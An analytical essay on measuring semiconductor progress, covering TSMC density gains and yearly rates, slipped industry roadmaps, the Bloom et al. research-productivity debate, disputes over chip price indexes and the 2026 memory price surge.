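A company's own efficiency figures can also conflict. Jones measured the bars in a TSMC chart and found a 55 percent gain in power efficiency from N3 to N2, although TSMC had announced a 30 percent improvement in power. Part of this difference is arithmetic, because a chip that uses 30 percent less power does 43 percent more work per unit of energy. The remaining gap is unexplained, and TSMC left the chart out of the final version of its paper.

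### From a new node to a yearly rate

To compare nodes with each other, one has to convert each improvement to a yearly rate. If density rises by a factor r over t years, then

yearly growth = r^(1/t) − 1

doubling time = t × ln 2 / ln r

TSMC usually publishes a "chip density" figure for a hypothetical chip. According to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC begins quietly volume production of 2nm-class chips*, that chip is 50 percent logic, 30 percent SRAM and 20 percent analog circuits, which handle signals such as radio waves and shrink poorly. Its density rose 30 percent from N5 to N3E and 15 percent from N3E to N2.

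These averages can be taken apart to estimate logic alone. Suppose that the percentages are shares of the older chip's area and that analog circuits didn't shrink. For the step from N3E to N2, the areas must satisfy

0.5 / (logic gain) + 0.3 / 1.11 + 0.2 = 1 / 1.15

so logic became about 25 percent denser. The same calculation gives 75 percent for the step from N5 to N3E. If analog circuits became 10 percent denser each time, the estimates for logic fall to about 20 and 64 percent. Across both steps, logic density roughly doubled.

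TSMC aims for A14 to be 25 percent denser than N2P, the improved version of N2. Hardwareluxx also reports narrower figures of 22 percent for transistors in a chip layout and 23 percent for logic on silicon. Volume production is due in the second half of 2028, according to *TSMC's A14 1.4nm-class node is ready for chip design* (Shilov, 2026).

| Measure | From | To | Increase (%) | Years | Growth a year (%) | Doubling time (years) |
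| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chip density | N5 (2020) | N3E (late 2023) | 30 | 3.5 | 7.8 | 9 |
| Chip density | N3E (late 2023) | N2 (late 2025) | 15 | 2 | 7.2 | 10 |
| Density, target | N2 (late 2025) | A14 (late 2028) | 25 | 3 | 7.7 | 9 |
| Density, target | N2P (late 2026) | A14 (late 2028) | 25 | 2 | 11.8 | 6 |
| Logic, estimated | N5 (2020) | N2 (late 2025) | 97–119 | 5.5 | 13–15 | 5–6 |
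| SRAM | N5 (2020) | N2 (late 2025) | 18 | 5.5 | 3.0 | 23 |
| SRAM, target | N2 (late 2025) | A14 (late 2028) | 28 | 3 | 8.6 | 8 |

Bloom and colleagues use the classic rate for Moore's law, 35 percent a year, which doubles density every 2.3 years. At that rate, density would have risen more than fivefold between N5 and N2. Instead, logic density roughly doubled, chip density rose by half, and SRAM density rose by less than a fifth. Density growth has slowed a great deal on all three measures, even though their yearly rates differ by a factor of about five.

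The two rows for A14 density show how much the starting point matters. TSMC lists the same density gain over N3E for N2P as for N2, so the improvement to A14 is 25 percent from either. But N2P arrived about a year later, so the annual growth rate is almost 12 percent when measured from N2P and less than 8 percent when measured from N2. Using an improvement of 22 percent instead of 25 makes a smaller difference, lowering the N2-based rate to 6.9 percent.

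The size of the improvement also depends on the starting node. N2 was 15 percent denser than N3E, but N3P, an update to N3E in the second half of 2024, was 4 percent denser than N3E, so N2 was only about 11 percent denser than N3P, the node it replaced as TSMC's best.

Nearly all of these figures come from the manufacturer, which has become less open about them. Jones complains that TSMC's paper on N2 gave no wire or gate spacing and no SRAM cell size. Outsiders can measure these dimensions by taking chips apart, but only after they go on sale.

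### Why a long gap looks like a halt

Density at the frontier jumps when a new node enters production and then barely moves until the next one, because each node needs new equipment and new design rules. Chipmakers used to introduce a new generation about every two years and now take about three, with small updates in between, according to Tom's Hardware's article on the imec roadmap. For example, TSMC expects N2U in 2028 to have 2 to 3 percent denser logic than N2P, and A13 in 2029 to take up 6 percent less area than A14.

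These steps can badly distort a measured growth rate. Suppose that a new node arrives exactly every three years, is 25 percent denser than the last, and is not updated after launch. The true growth rate is 7.7 percent a year. Measuring from the day after one launch to the day before the next shows no growth in three years, while measuring from the day before a launch to the day after the next one includes two jumps and shows growth of 16 percent a year. Over ten years the gap narrows, and the result is 6.9 percent a year if the period includes three jumps or 9.3 percent if it includes four.

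Measuring from launch to launch removes this error but gives no new figure until the next launch. When a node is late, it isn't immediately clear whether the delay is temporary or the schedule has permanently slowed. One company's problems also may not reflect the frontier. Intel canceled its 20A node, planned for 2024, while TSMC continued with its nodes.

A large slowdown is still visible after a single generation. Growth of 35 percent a year would make a node 2.5 times as dense as one from three years earlier, and no plausible choice of definition could make that look like an increase of 25 percent. A further slowdown from 7.7 to 5 percent a year would be harder to recognize, because the improvement per node would fall from 25 to 16 percent and differences in what TSMC counts could hide much of the change. It would probably take two or three more nodes, or six to nine years, to be confident,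 which is still much faster than detecting a half-point change in TFP growth.

### Slipped roadmaps

Industry roadmaps state years in advance when engineers expect to reach each dimension, but those dates have slipped repeatedly, so roadmaps may give less early warning than they seem to. *Lithography* (2015), from the ITRS, the predecessor of the IRDS, projected that logic chips would reach a metal half-pitch of 12 nanometers in 2019, 10 in 2021 and 6 in 2024. Five years later, the IRDS had moved 12 nanometers to 2022 and 10 to 2025, and projected 8 in 2028 with no further shrinkage after that. A later edition moved 8 nanometers to 2033 but added 7 for 2034, according to *The pace of progress, 4 years later*, Veedrac's review of the 2021 essay.

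A five-year delay is weaker evidence of a slowdown than it looks, because it has two possible causes. Engineers may be unable to print such fine wires at a reasonable cost, or they may have found easier ways to fit more transistors into the same area. The roadmap attributes the delay at least partly to the second cause. For example, moving the power wires to the back of the chip frees space on the front and makes cells smaller without finer lines. IRDS's *Lithography & Patterning* (2023) also projected that the area per device would shrink faster than the smallest printed features.

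There is also evidence of technical difficulty. The 2020 roadmap marked most of its line widths as having known manufacturing solutions, but not 8 nanometers for logic. Measured density is no longer growing at close to its old rate, as it would be if the alternatives had fully made up for the coarser wires. The delay therefore probably reflects some real slowing as well as a change of method.

Earlier experience suggests that not every delay should be treated this way. Extreme ultraviolet lithography, which uses light of a much shorter wavelength to print finer patterns, was on industry roadmaps from 2001 but reached mass production only shortly before the 2020 edition. Density kept rising in the meantime because manufacturers used the older equipment to print each layer in several passes.

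Roadmaps can also be too pessimistic. *Roadmap Says CMOS Ends ~2024* (Merritt, 2017) reported that engineers working on the IRDS expected traditional scaling to end by about 2024. Imec now expects gate pitch to keep shrinking until around 2030. The 2017 forecast came within two years of the roadmap that overestimated how quickly wires would shrink.

### A forecast that scaling would continue

Veedrac's 2021 essay is a useful test because it argued carefully against the common view that Moore's law was failing. Veedrac plotted the density of leading chips over fifty years and found that it doubled every 2.5 years, or grew 32 percent a year, with very little deviation. People had been predicting the end of the trend for decades, so Veedrac argued that another prediction needed better evidence. Veedrac read the industry roadmap as implying about a billion transistors per square millimeter by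 2028.

That now looks far too high. In early 2024, SemiWiki projected that logic would not reach about 757 million transistors per square millimeter until 2034.

In the review, written about four years after the essay, Veedrac found that the densest chips on sale were about 35 percent denser than Apple's M1 chip from 2020. A doubling every 2.5 years would have made them four times as dense as the M1. Part of the shortfall is explained by the M1 being above the trend line, but it would have had to be three times as dense as the trend predicted for the newer chips to be on the line.

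Veedrac judged that density was below trend, though not by much more than it had often been just before a major node, and that the evidence "certainly favours Moore hitting issues." The first judgment seems generous, because N2 was about to arrive but its 15 percent gain in chip density could not close a gap that large. Veedrac admitted missing how serious the lack of progress in SRAM would be. DRAM, however, had improved more than Veedrac expected in the essay.

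The essay's error would have been hard to avoid with density data alone. In late 2021 the newest chip on the chart was the M1, which was above the trend, so a statistical test would not have detected a slowdown. The disappointing chips came out from 2023 onward. Component data gave a somewhat earlier and clearer signal, since the trade publication WikiChip Fuse pointed out in 2023 that N3E's SRAM cell was identical to N5's.

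Veedrac could not test another of the essay's claims, that performance on AI tasks would rise with transistor density. Specialized design had improved AI chips so much that any effect of density was "lost in the noise."

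## Can innovation get harder while the trend stays straight?

The research effort behind a technology can change well before its trend does, so tracking that effort may give earlier warning of a slowdown. Bloom and colleagues measured this effort for semiconductors and several other fields.

### The idea production function

Their method is growth accounting for research instead of for output:

growth rate of a technology = research productivity × number of effective researchers

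Economists call this relationship an idea production function. Many of their models assume that research productivity is constant, so a fixed number of researchers can sustain the same growth rate forever, and doubling the number of researchers doubles the growth rate. Bloom and colleagues tested that assumption.

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" puts growth in the number of transistors on a chip at a constant 35 percent a year from 1971 to 2014. This rate is continuously compounded, so the number doubles every two years, not every 2.3 years as it would at a simple annual rate of 35 percent. Research effort grew 18-fold over the same period, so research productivity fell by a factor of 18, or 6.8 percent a year, halving about every ten years.

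They assumed the 35 percent growth rate instead of measuring growth year by year, so the estimated fall in research productivity depends entirely on the growth in research effort. They point out that any slowing of Moore's law would make the fall larger. But because they assumed constant growth, their series could not have shown a slowdown in the technology itself. They also count transistors per processor, so making chips bigger counts as progress too.

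### How to count effective researchers

Companies report research spending more consistently than numbers of researchers. Bloom and colleagues added up the research and development (R&D) spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers, then divided it by the average income of men with at least four years of college to get a number of "effective researchers". If an industry spends $100 million when that income is $50,000, and later $400 million when it is $100,000, its research effort doubles from 2,000 effective researchers to 4,000, although its spending quadruples.

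Wages generally rise faster than prices, so adjusting for consumer prices instead of wages would make measured effort grow faster and research productivity fall faster. Dividing by wages also partly corrects for talent, since less able researchers should earn less and therefore count for less. But if wider access to college lowered the average ability of graduates, their average pay would rise too slowly and effort growth would be overstated. Bloom and colleagues repeated the calculation with GDP per person in place of graduate pay and got similar results.

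The choice of firms matters much more.

| R&D included | Fall in research productivity, 1971–2014 (factor) | Fall per year (%) | Years to halve |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main estimate | 18 | 6.8 | 10.3 |
| Each firm's R&D weighted by its share of semiconductor patents | 8 | 4.8 | 14.5 |
| Same, with less weight on conglomerates and newer specialist firms | 11 | 5.6 | 12.3 |
| All R&D of chip firms, less weight on conglomerates | 26 | 7.6 | 9.1 |
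| Intel only, weighted by patents | 347 | 13.6 | 5.1 |

The Intel figure is a poor guide to the industry. Intel was a young company in 1971 and did only 0.4 percent of the semiconductor research in the sample, so its later growth mostly reflects its rise from a start-up to a giant.

The factor of 8 is a more serious alternative. Semiconductor patents fell from 75 percent of Intel's total in 1970 to 8 percent in 2010, so counting all of its research as work on transistors would clearly overstate the effort. Other patents can also help fit more transistors on a chip, so counting only 8 percent may understate it. Even an eightfold fall in research productivity means that the industry had to double its research effort every fourteen or fifteen years to stay on trend.

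### Other fields and the whole economy

Bloom and colleagues found falling research productivity in most of the other cases they examined, though the rate varied widely.

| Field | Period | Rise in research effort (factor) | Research productivity, change per year (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Corn yields, seed research only | 1969–2009 | 23 | −9.9 |
| Cotton yields, including crop protection | 1969–2009 | 1.7 | +1.3 |
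| New drugs approved | 1970–2015 | 9 | −3.5 |
| Heart disease, clinical trials | 1968–2011 | 24 | −7.2 |
| All cancers, all publications | 1975–2006 | 3.5 | −0.6 |
| Whole US economy | 1930s–2000s | 23 | −5.1 |

Research productivity doesn't always decline steadily. For cancer, it rose until the mid-1980s. For new drugs, it had fallen by a factor of 11 by 2007, then partly recovered, leaving an overall fall by a factor of 5 by 2014. Among listed companies, it fell by roughly 10 percent a year on average, but this sample is less reliable because it includes only decades in which a firm grew. A follow-up by Böeing and Hünermund, mentioned by the blog Nintil, extended the analysis beyond the United States.

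For the whole economy, Bloom and colleagues measured research output by TFP growth. Research productivity fell by a factor of 41 between the 1930s and the 2000s. Rising effort accounts for a factor of 23, and slower TFP growth for less than a factor of 2. The economy therefore had to double research effort about every thirteen years to keep growing at the same rate.

Bloom and colleagues measure how much harder a technology becomes to improve as it advances by dividing the yearly fall in research productivity by the yearly growth in the technology. The result is about 0.2 for chips (6.8 divided by 35) and about 3.4 for the whole economy, so an equal percentage improvement makes further progress much harder in the average field than in chips. They argue that chips appear to be one of the worst cases only because demand for better chips was strong enough to justify an enormous increase in research,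 which made research productivity fall quickly.

### What counts as an idea?

Guzey, Rischel and colleagues (2021), in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, object that the result depends on an arbitrary definition. Bloom and colleagues define an idea as something that raises the number of transistors by a fixed percentage. If an idea instead adds a fixed number of transistors, semiconductor research became 64,197 times more productive between 1971 and 2014, because the number of transistors added to a chip each year grew more than a millionfold.

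The definition also changes between fields. Bloom and colleagues count years of life gained in medicine because life expectancy has risen in a roughly straight line. Crop yields have too, but there they use percentage growth. Guzey and colleagues argue that fitting the definition to past progress makes the output of ideas look constant. Research productivity then has to fall whenever the number of researchers rises.

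In a reply that Guzey and colleagues published with their essay, Bloom and colleagues say that ideas have no natural unit and that they are asking whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. If even linear growth takes exponentially more research, the case for their conclusion is stronger. Bloom and colleagues had conceded in an earlier working paper that a title about exponential growth might be more accurate.

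The objection is a fair criticism of the title and of broad claims about "ideas," but it does little to weaken the semiconductor result. Forecasters extrapolate the percentage growth in transistors, so they need to know how much effort it takes to sustain that rate.

### Does the evidence support the general claim?

Guzey and colleagues also reject TFP as a measure of innovation. US TFP fell by about 2 percent between 1973 and 1982, while the number of transistors on a chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000 and life expectancy rose by 2.6 years. Italy's TFP was lower in 2019 than in 1970, although its income per person had doubled.

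TFP misses some innovation, but the missing part would have to be implausibly large to reverse the result. With constant research productivity, a 23-fold rise in effort should have raised growth from 1.5 percent a year to about 35 percent. Even if true growth in the 2000s was twice as high as measured, research productivity would still have fallen by a factor of about 20. The measure of effort is weaker, because it includes investment in software, music, books and films as well as R&D.

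The semiconductor case may also be weak evidence about innovation in general. A researcher a century ago might have found vacuum tubes increasingly hard to improve without foreseeing that transistors would replace them. Guzey and colleagues quote Nicholas Bloom as accepting that individual fields eventually slow down, and that the real question is whether enough new ones appear. The case studies test whether research productivity is constant within a field, so the general claim has to rest mainly on the whole-economy figures. The semiconductor case is still the relevant one for forecasting chips.

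Guzey and colleagues show how a few assumptions could erase the 18-fold rise in effort. Weighting research by semiconductor patents reduces the rise to 8-fold. If half of semiconductor research now goes to other products, such as sensors and solar cells, it falls to 4-fold. A fourfold loss of talent to software and other industries would reduce the factor to 1, meaning no increase, and growing bureaucracy within companies could halve it again. They present this as a hypothetical exercise, and they too find it implausible that effort stayed constant.

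The talent adjustment assumes that pay reflects ability, which may not be true. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak earned about $25,000 as an engineer at Hewlett-Packard in 1976, when the average for male graduates was $20,516. If the best engineers are paid only slightly more than average ones, dividing spending by wages misses most of the effect of losing them.

But if talent is lost or bureaucracy grows, maintaining the trend still takes more research effort. The warning therefore still applies, even though the explanation for falling research productivity changes. Only the first two adjustments remove research unrelated to transistor density, and after them effort still rises fourfold, doubling about every 21 years.

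### Are patents getting harder to produce?

In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) separately tested whether research still produces ideas, measured by patents, and whether ideas still produce growth. Their data link US patents to nearly all private employers outside farming from 1977 to 2021.

Patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of R&D rose to about 1.5 times their initial level. The ratio fell among listed companies, which may explain why earlier studies found a decline. When a firm raised its R&D by 10 percent, its patents rose by about 2.5 percent in the late 1970s and by nearly 5 percent in the 2010s.

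The link between patents and growth also persisted. In 1977–1982, a firm whose stock of patents grew 10 percentage points faster had 1.2 points more growth in sales per worker over the five years. By 2012–2017, the figure was 3.7 points. But the growth common to all patenting firms declined, after allowing for their patents, size and age. Fort and colleagues suggest that firms may be learning less from one another's inventions.

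These results weaken the claim that companies are running out of ideas, but they are compatible with much of what Bloom and colleagues found. In the new data, too, R&D roughly tripled and patents multiplied while the growth rate of sales per worker stayed fairly flat. Exponential growth therefore got harder to achieve.

Patents are also an imperfect measure of ideas, because companies keep some inventions secret and a patent can cover a minor change or a major one. Fort and colleagues therefore also looked at citations and at "breakthrough" patents, whose text differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones. Breakthroughs per R&D dollar surged during the computer and internet boom, then fell back, but ended above their starting level. This evidence doesn't directly test the semiconductor result, because a rise in patents doesn't show that transistor density became easier to increase.

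Other researchers have proposed different reasons why more research has not produced more growth. In work summarized in Marginal Revolution's *The Rising Returns to R&D* (2025), Ando, Bessen and Wang found that returns to R&D in US manufacturing rose sharply between 1976 and 2018, but that new technology also became obsolete faster. A firm could get more from each project and still need more projects to stay ahead. Growiec, McAdam and Mućk found that researchers and research equipment are hard to substitute for each other, and that equipment, not ideas, is in short supply. An essay in Asterisk suggests that ideas may have become harder to sell.

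The explanation matters for predictions that AI will speed up innovation. If the main constraint is how little each researcher adds, then a large supply of AI researchers could relieve it, as Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* points out. If the constraint lies in what happens after the invention, more researchers would help less. (Goldschlag, one of the researchers behind the new patent study, works at the same organization.)

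### When does rising effort become a warning?

Falling research productivity alone is a poor predictor of a slowdown. On the main estimate, semiconductor research productivity had halved by about 1981, and again by 1992, 2002 and 2012. A forecaster who expected each halving to end the trend would have been wrong several times over thirty years.

R&D spending can keep rising for a long time. If an industry spends 15 percent of its revenue on R&D, and that spending grows 3 percentage points a year faster than revenue, the share takes about 23 years to reach 30 percent. The share can't rise forever, but the effort data don't show where companies or their investors will stop. Higher revenue, government subsidies or cheap AI researchers would postpone that point.

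A slowdown in the growth of research effort is a better warning. Bloom and colleagues describe a model in which a technology needs ever more researchers just to maintain its growth rate. Under their semiconductor estimates, if research effort stopped growing, the doubling time would lengthen by about seven weeks every year, from two years to 2.7 after five years and four after fifteen. The cause of a slowdown could therefore be visible in research budgets years before much of its effect appeared in density.

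The lead could be even longer for the whole economy, where the effect would be far harder to see. If research effort stopped growing, TFP growth in the same model would take about 19 years to halve, from 1.5 percent to 0.75 percent. With a yearly scatter of 1.7 percentage points, even a sudden fall of that size would take about 40 years to detect.

However, real slowdowns can be less gradual. If semiconductor effort had stopped growing in 2014, the model would predict a doubling time of about 3.5 years by 2025, but logic density has recently taken five or six years to double. The comparison is rough because the model estimates transistors per processor, not density. Still, the gap is wide enough to suggest that the model, which was fitted to four decades of steady growth, would have underestimated how sharply density growth could fall.

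## Do chip prices show the pace of innovation?

Neither transistor density nor research effort shows how much more computing a dollar buys. A price index that holds a chip's quality constant should show this, and it also carries semiconductor progress into the productivity accounts. Statisticians can add up what chipmakers earn, but they calculate real output by dividing those earnings by a price index:

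real output = revenue / price index

If revenue is flat, real output grows about 9 percent when the price index falls 8 percent, and about 75 percent when it falls 43 percent. If the industry uses the same workers and machines, its TFP grows by the same amount as its output.

From 2008 to 2013, the US Producer Price Index (PPI), the official measure of what producers charge, fell 8 percent a year for microprocessors, the main processing chips in computers. An index that Byrne, Oliner and Sichel constructed for much the same chips in *How Fast are Semiconductor Prices Falling?* (2015) fell 43 percent a year. At those rates, a chip of a given quality would cost 66 percent of its original price after five years on the official index and 6 percent on theirs.

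The choice hardly affects GDP, because most chips are parts of other products and GDP counts only the final product. It mainly changes how much progress is attributed to chipmakers and how much to the firms that buy their chips. But it matters a great deal to anyone who uses chip prices to measure innovation.

### Matched-model and hedonic indexes

A matched-model index follows the price of the same product over time, so a new chip affects it only from its second period on sale. A hedonic index uses a regression to estimate how price depends on quality, then measures how much the price of a given quality has changed. A simple version compares two years:

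ln(price) = a + b × ln(performance) + d × (0 in the first year, 1 in the second)

price change = e^d − 1

Suppose chip A costs $300 in year 1 and scores 100 on a speed test. In year 2, chip B appears at the same price and scores 150. Assume for simplicity that price is proportional to performance (b = 1). A point on the test then costs $3 with chip A in year 1 and $2 with chip B in year 2. Whether the indexes agree depends on what the manufacturer does with chip A.

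| Price of chip A in year 2 | Matched-model index (%) | Hedonic index, new chips only (%) | Hedonic index, all chips (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cut to $200 | −33 | −33 | −33 |
| Kept at $300 | 0 | −33 | −18 |

If the manufacturer cuts chip A to $200, both chips cost $2 a point and every method gives the same answer. If chip A stays at $300, the matched-model index doesn't change, because chip B has no earlier price. If the manufacturer repeats this every year, the index will stay flat even though each new chip is 50 percent faster for the same price. A hedonic index of all chips shows only part of the fall in price per point, because it gives chip A as much weight as chip B even if hardly anyone still buys chip A.

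### Intel stops cutting its prices

Intel, the dominant manufacturer, largely stopped cutting the list prices of its older chips. The final version of *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?* (Byrne, Oliner and Sichel, 2017) tracked the list prices of Intel's desktop processors. Every model introduced in 2000 and 2001 had a price cut within a year, compared with about 60 percent of models from 2004–2009 and about 20 percent of those from 2010–2012. Nobody outside Intel knows why. Intel may have decided to earn more from older chips, or it may have given large customers private discounts without changing the list price. In either case, a matched-model index based on list prices is inaccurate.

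Byrne and colleagues therefore used only the first four quarters of prices for each model. They measured quality with the SPEC benchmarks, standard tests of how fast a processor completes tasks such as speech recognition. For comparison, they also ran versions of the analysis that used all prices, and versions that measured quality by technical characteristics such as clock speed and number of cores.

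| Price change per year (%) | 2000–2004 | 2004–2009 | 2009–2013 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Official index (PPI) | −48 | −26 | −6 |
| Hedonic, benchmarks, early prices | −42 | −46 | −42 |
| Hedonic, benchmarks, all prices | −40 | −42 | −27 |
| Hedonic, characteristics, early prices | −41 | −18 | −14 |
| Hedonic, characteristics, all prices | −41 | −25 | −12 |

A rough check supports doubts about the official producer price index, which implies that quality-adjusted chip prices stayed nearly flat. The average list price of newly introduced chips fell 11 percent a year from 2000 to 2013, and benchmark performance rose 29 percent a year from 2004 to 2013. Dividing price by performance gives a fall of about 31 percent a year in the price of performance. Quality-adjusted prices could have stayed nearly flat only if new chips had become more expensive.

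The price index's steady decline of 42 to 46 percent a year is less convincing as evidence that innovation continued at its old pace, because performance was improving more slowly. It rose by 60 percent a year in the 1990s, 41 percent in 2000–2004 and 29 percent after that. The index doesn't reflect this slowdown, partly because customers had started paying a much larger premium for speed. A chip with 10 percent higher performance cost 9 to 12 percent more in the regressions for 2000–2003 and about 28 percent more in those for 2007–2012, so the same gain in speed counted as a larger gain in quality.

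The average for 2009–2013 also depends heavily on one year. The regression coefficients imply that prices fell 64 percent between 2010 and 2011 and an average of about 32 percent a year in the other three years, including only 22 percent in the last.

### Flamm's evidence of a slowdown

The economist Kenneth Flamm thinks the slowdown in price declines was real. *Measuring Moore's Law* (Flamm 2020) first examines chip prices that Intel could not have distorted. Korean and Japanese price indexes for memory chips fell 27 to 38 percent a year from 2005 to 2011, but from 2011 to 2016 their yearly changes ranged from a fall of 14 percent to a rise of 2 percent. Foundries, which manufacture chips that other companies design, cut their quality-adjusted prices by 16 percent in 2005 but only 8 percent in 2010.

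Flamm then built a separate hedonic price index for Intel's desktop processors, using twelve characteristics, including clock speed, memory and power use. The index fell about 50 percent a year from late 2001 to early 2004, 35 percent a year from 2006 to 2009, and only 3.5 percent a year from late 2010 to mid-2014.

Flamm objects to the benchmark index mainly because benchmarks reflect a chip's value to its user but not everything that affects its cost. Two chips with the same score may differ in size, memory or power use, and so in what they cost to make. If these features change over time along with performance, their effect can appear as a fall in prices in a regression that omits them. In a simulation where the price of a given chip fell by $10, a regression that controlled only for speed estimated a fall of $75. This shows that the bias can be large, but its size in the simulation depends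 on invented numbers and could be quite different for Intel's real chips.

Flamm also argues that a chip's first four quarters are unrepresentative because Intel usually sells most of its chips later, but that probably doesn't explain the disagreement. Flamm reports that two economists at the Bureau of Labor Statistics, Steven Sawyer and Alvin So, found rapid price declines when they used early prices and measured quality with benchmarks alone. The declines became much smaller when they added chip characteristics, and statistical tests rejected leaving the characteristics out. The two sides' results therefore differ mainly because they measure quality differently.

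Byrne and colleagues reply that anyone who accepts an index based on characteristics must believe that chips hardly improved after 2004, or that customers didn't care about the improvements. In their own regressions on chip characteristics, measured quality stalled along with clock speeds, although Intel kept improving performance in other ways.

Flamm's index avoids some of this problem by giving each new chip design its own price level in the regression. But when a new design first appears, its price level absorbs whatever extra value it offers, so only designs on sale in both months affect the measured price change. If Intel doesn't change the list prices of those designs, the index barely moves. It therefore behaves much like a matched-model index. Flamm's matched-model index for the same chips fell 2.3 percent a year after late 2010, close to the 3.5 percent annual decline in the hedonic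 index.

Flamm compared Intel's list prices with retail prices for 163 processor models sold between 2000 and 2010 to test whether list prices still tracked what people paid. He found no change in the relationship between the two after 2006. This is evidence against hidden discounts for small buyers, but large computer makers may have received discounts that shops did not. The retail data also end just as Intel almost stopped changing its list prices.

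Byrne and colleagues' data are good evidence that the PPI was wrong when it showed prices barely changing. Customers who bought new desktop processors were still getting much more performance for their money each year. Flamm's data are good evidence that price declines slowed across several kinds of chips, which data on desktop processors alone could not show. Neither dataset is enough to determine how fast Intel's true prices fell, because neither includes what its largest customers paid.

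The official index, the PPI, would have been a poor early warning. Its decline had already slowed sharply by 2010, but Intel kept introducing new process nodes about every two years until 2014, then took five years to introduce the next one. A forecaster who took the PPI's slowdown as a sign of trouble in chip manufacturing would have been proved right, but the index had slowed largely because Intel had changed how it set list prices.

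Sawyer and So (2017), in *A New Approach for Quality Adjusting PPI Microprocessors*, attribute the slower fall in the official index after 2009 to a major producer's pricing. The Bureau of Labor Statistics has switched to a hedonic model for desktop processors that combines a benchmark score with a few chip characteristics, and it plans to re-estimate the model every quarter. Adams and Sawyer (2024), in *Hedonic Price Indexes under Static Pricing*, find that most price changes still happen when a new chip replaces an old one. The measured price change therefore depends heavily on how statisticians value the difference between the two chips.

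### Technology and profit margins in the 1990s

Prices can also fall because a manufacturer accepts a smaller profit. This was a plausible explanation for why chip prices started falling faster in the late 1990s, when Intel faced stronger competition. Intel's margin, the share of its microprocessor revenue left after manufacturing costs, shrank from 88 percent in 1993 to 73 percent in 1999.

Aizcorbe (2005), in *Why Are Semiconductor Price Indexes Falling So Fast?*, used industry estimates of Intel's prices, sales and costs to separate the causes of the fall in chip price indexes. The average price of a chip equals its manufacturing cost times a markup. If the quality-adjusted price falls faster than the average price, the difference is the improvement in quality. The figures are in percentage points per quarter.

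| Contribution to price change | 1993–1995 | 1996–1999 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Better quality | −16.8 | −26.0 |
| Manufacturing cost per chip | +5.5 | +2.5 |
| Smaller markup | −5.8 | −5.8 |
| Total | −17.1 | −29.3 |

Shrinking markups account for about a quarter of the fall in prices over the whole period, but for none of its acceleration. Three quarters of the acceleration came from quality, and the rest from manufacturing costs rising more slowly.

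Quality is measured as a residual, as technology is in TFP. Aizcorbe measures it by how much more customers pay for a new chip than for an old one sold at the same time. That was reasonable while Intel regularly cut the prices of its older chips. But if eager buyers became willing to pay more to get the newest chip first, the method would also count that as better quality.

There is engineering evidence for faster progress. Around the mid-1990s, the industry began introducing nodes every two years instead of every three. But Flamm's comparison of launch dates shows that Intel was also catching up with memory makers. In 1991 it adopted a new node three years after they did, and by 1997 it had caught up. For a few years, Intel's chips could therefore improve faster than the best available manufacturing technology, so its prices exaggerate how much progress in that technology sped up.

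Weaker competition and higher margins may partly explain why Flamm found that chip prices fell more slowly after 2010. Intel faced less competition from AMD, and Flamm describes a determined effort by Intel to raise its margins. In memory, three companies accounted for 80 to 90 percent of DRAM sales by 2011. Flamm's price indexes can't separate the effect of weaker competition from that of slower technological progress.

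### Cost per transistor

Manufacturing cost should be a better guide to technology than price, because it excludes profit. For a transistor, it is

cost per transistor = processing cost per square millimeter × square millimeters per transistor

For decades, each new node halved the area of a transistor, while the cost of processing a given area of silicon rose only slowly. If the processing cost per area stays constant, a new node every three years lowers the cost per transistor by 21 percent a year, and one every two years lowers it by 29 percent. Chipmakers kept processing costs down partly by moving to larger wafers, the silicon discs on which they make chips. They last did this around 2002. Intel expected another move at its 22-nanometer node, but it never happened.

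Companies rarely publish their costs, and Intel's figures contradict each other. Flamm compared charts that Intel showed its investors in 2012 and 2015.

| New node (nm) | First shipped | Change in cost per transistor per year, 2012 chart (%) | Same, 2015 chart (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90 | 2004 | −32 | −12 |
| 65 | 2006 | −30 | −16 |
| 45 | 2007 | −28 | −18 |
| 32 | 2010 | −18 | −14 |
| 22 | 2012 | −18 | −13 |
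| 14 | 2014 | – | −19 |

The 2012 chart shows a clear slowdown after 2007, but the 2015 chart shows no lasting one. Intel used charts like the 2015 one to argue that Moore's law was continuing. Flamm thinks Intel had probably switched from the transistor density of actual chips to a theoretical density that leaves out some of the space needed for wiring.

Intel expected cost per transistor to fall 21 percent a year with its 10-nanometer node, assuming a launch in 2017. The node arrived about two years late, which reduces the annual fall to less than 10 percent even if the cost matched the forecast.

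Several companies that bought their chips from foundries, however, complained that cost per transistor had stopped falling, or had even risen, at the 20-nanometer generation. They and Intel could both have been right, because a new generation can lower costs for a company that makes chips in large volumes while raising them for a smaller one. A set of the patterned masks used to print a chip cost $450,000 to $700,000 at 130 nanometers and $10 million to $18 million at 14. A $14 million set adds $2,800 to the cost of each wafer if the customer orders 5,000 wafers, but only $28 if it orders 500,000.

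Smaller density gains also mean that a smaller rise in wafer costs can stop cost per transistor from falling. When a node doubled density, cost per transistor fell as long as the cost of processing a wafer less than doubled. TSMC's N2 is 15 percent denser than N3E, so its cost per transistor is lower only if processing a wafer costs less than 15 percent more.

### The memory price surge of 2026

Memory prices have recently risen so steeply that, if they measured technology, they would show it going backward. Contract prices for conventional DRAM rose 45 to 50 percent in the last quarter of 2025, according to Evertiq's *Price rally lifts 4Q25 DRAM revenue 29.4% QoQ* (2026). The research firm TrendForce expected them to rise a further 90 to 95 percent in the next quarter, which would nearly triple prices in six months. In the third quarter of 2026, global DRAM revenue was 369 percent higher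 than a year earlier, while shipments were up only about 4 percent, according to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*. Average revenue per unit of memory was therefore about 4.5 times its level a year earlier.

The cause was demand from cloud companies, which ordered huge amounts of memory for AI data centers. Manufacturers moved their most advanced production to server memory and to the stacked, high-bandwidth memory that AI chips use, as Evertiq's *DRAM and NAND Flash prices to surge in Q1 2026* (2026) explains. This left less for phones and personal computers. If memory had become harder to make, manufacturers would probably have shipped less of it, but they shipped slightly more.

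The surge affects official statistics too. The PPI for semiconductors and other electronic components rose 26 percent in the year to April 2026, the largest increase since the series began in 1984 (O'Trakoun 2026, *AI's Imprint on Prices and Inflation*). A hedonic index wouldn't remove such an increase, because the same memory chip costs more.

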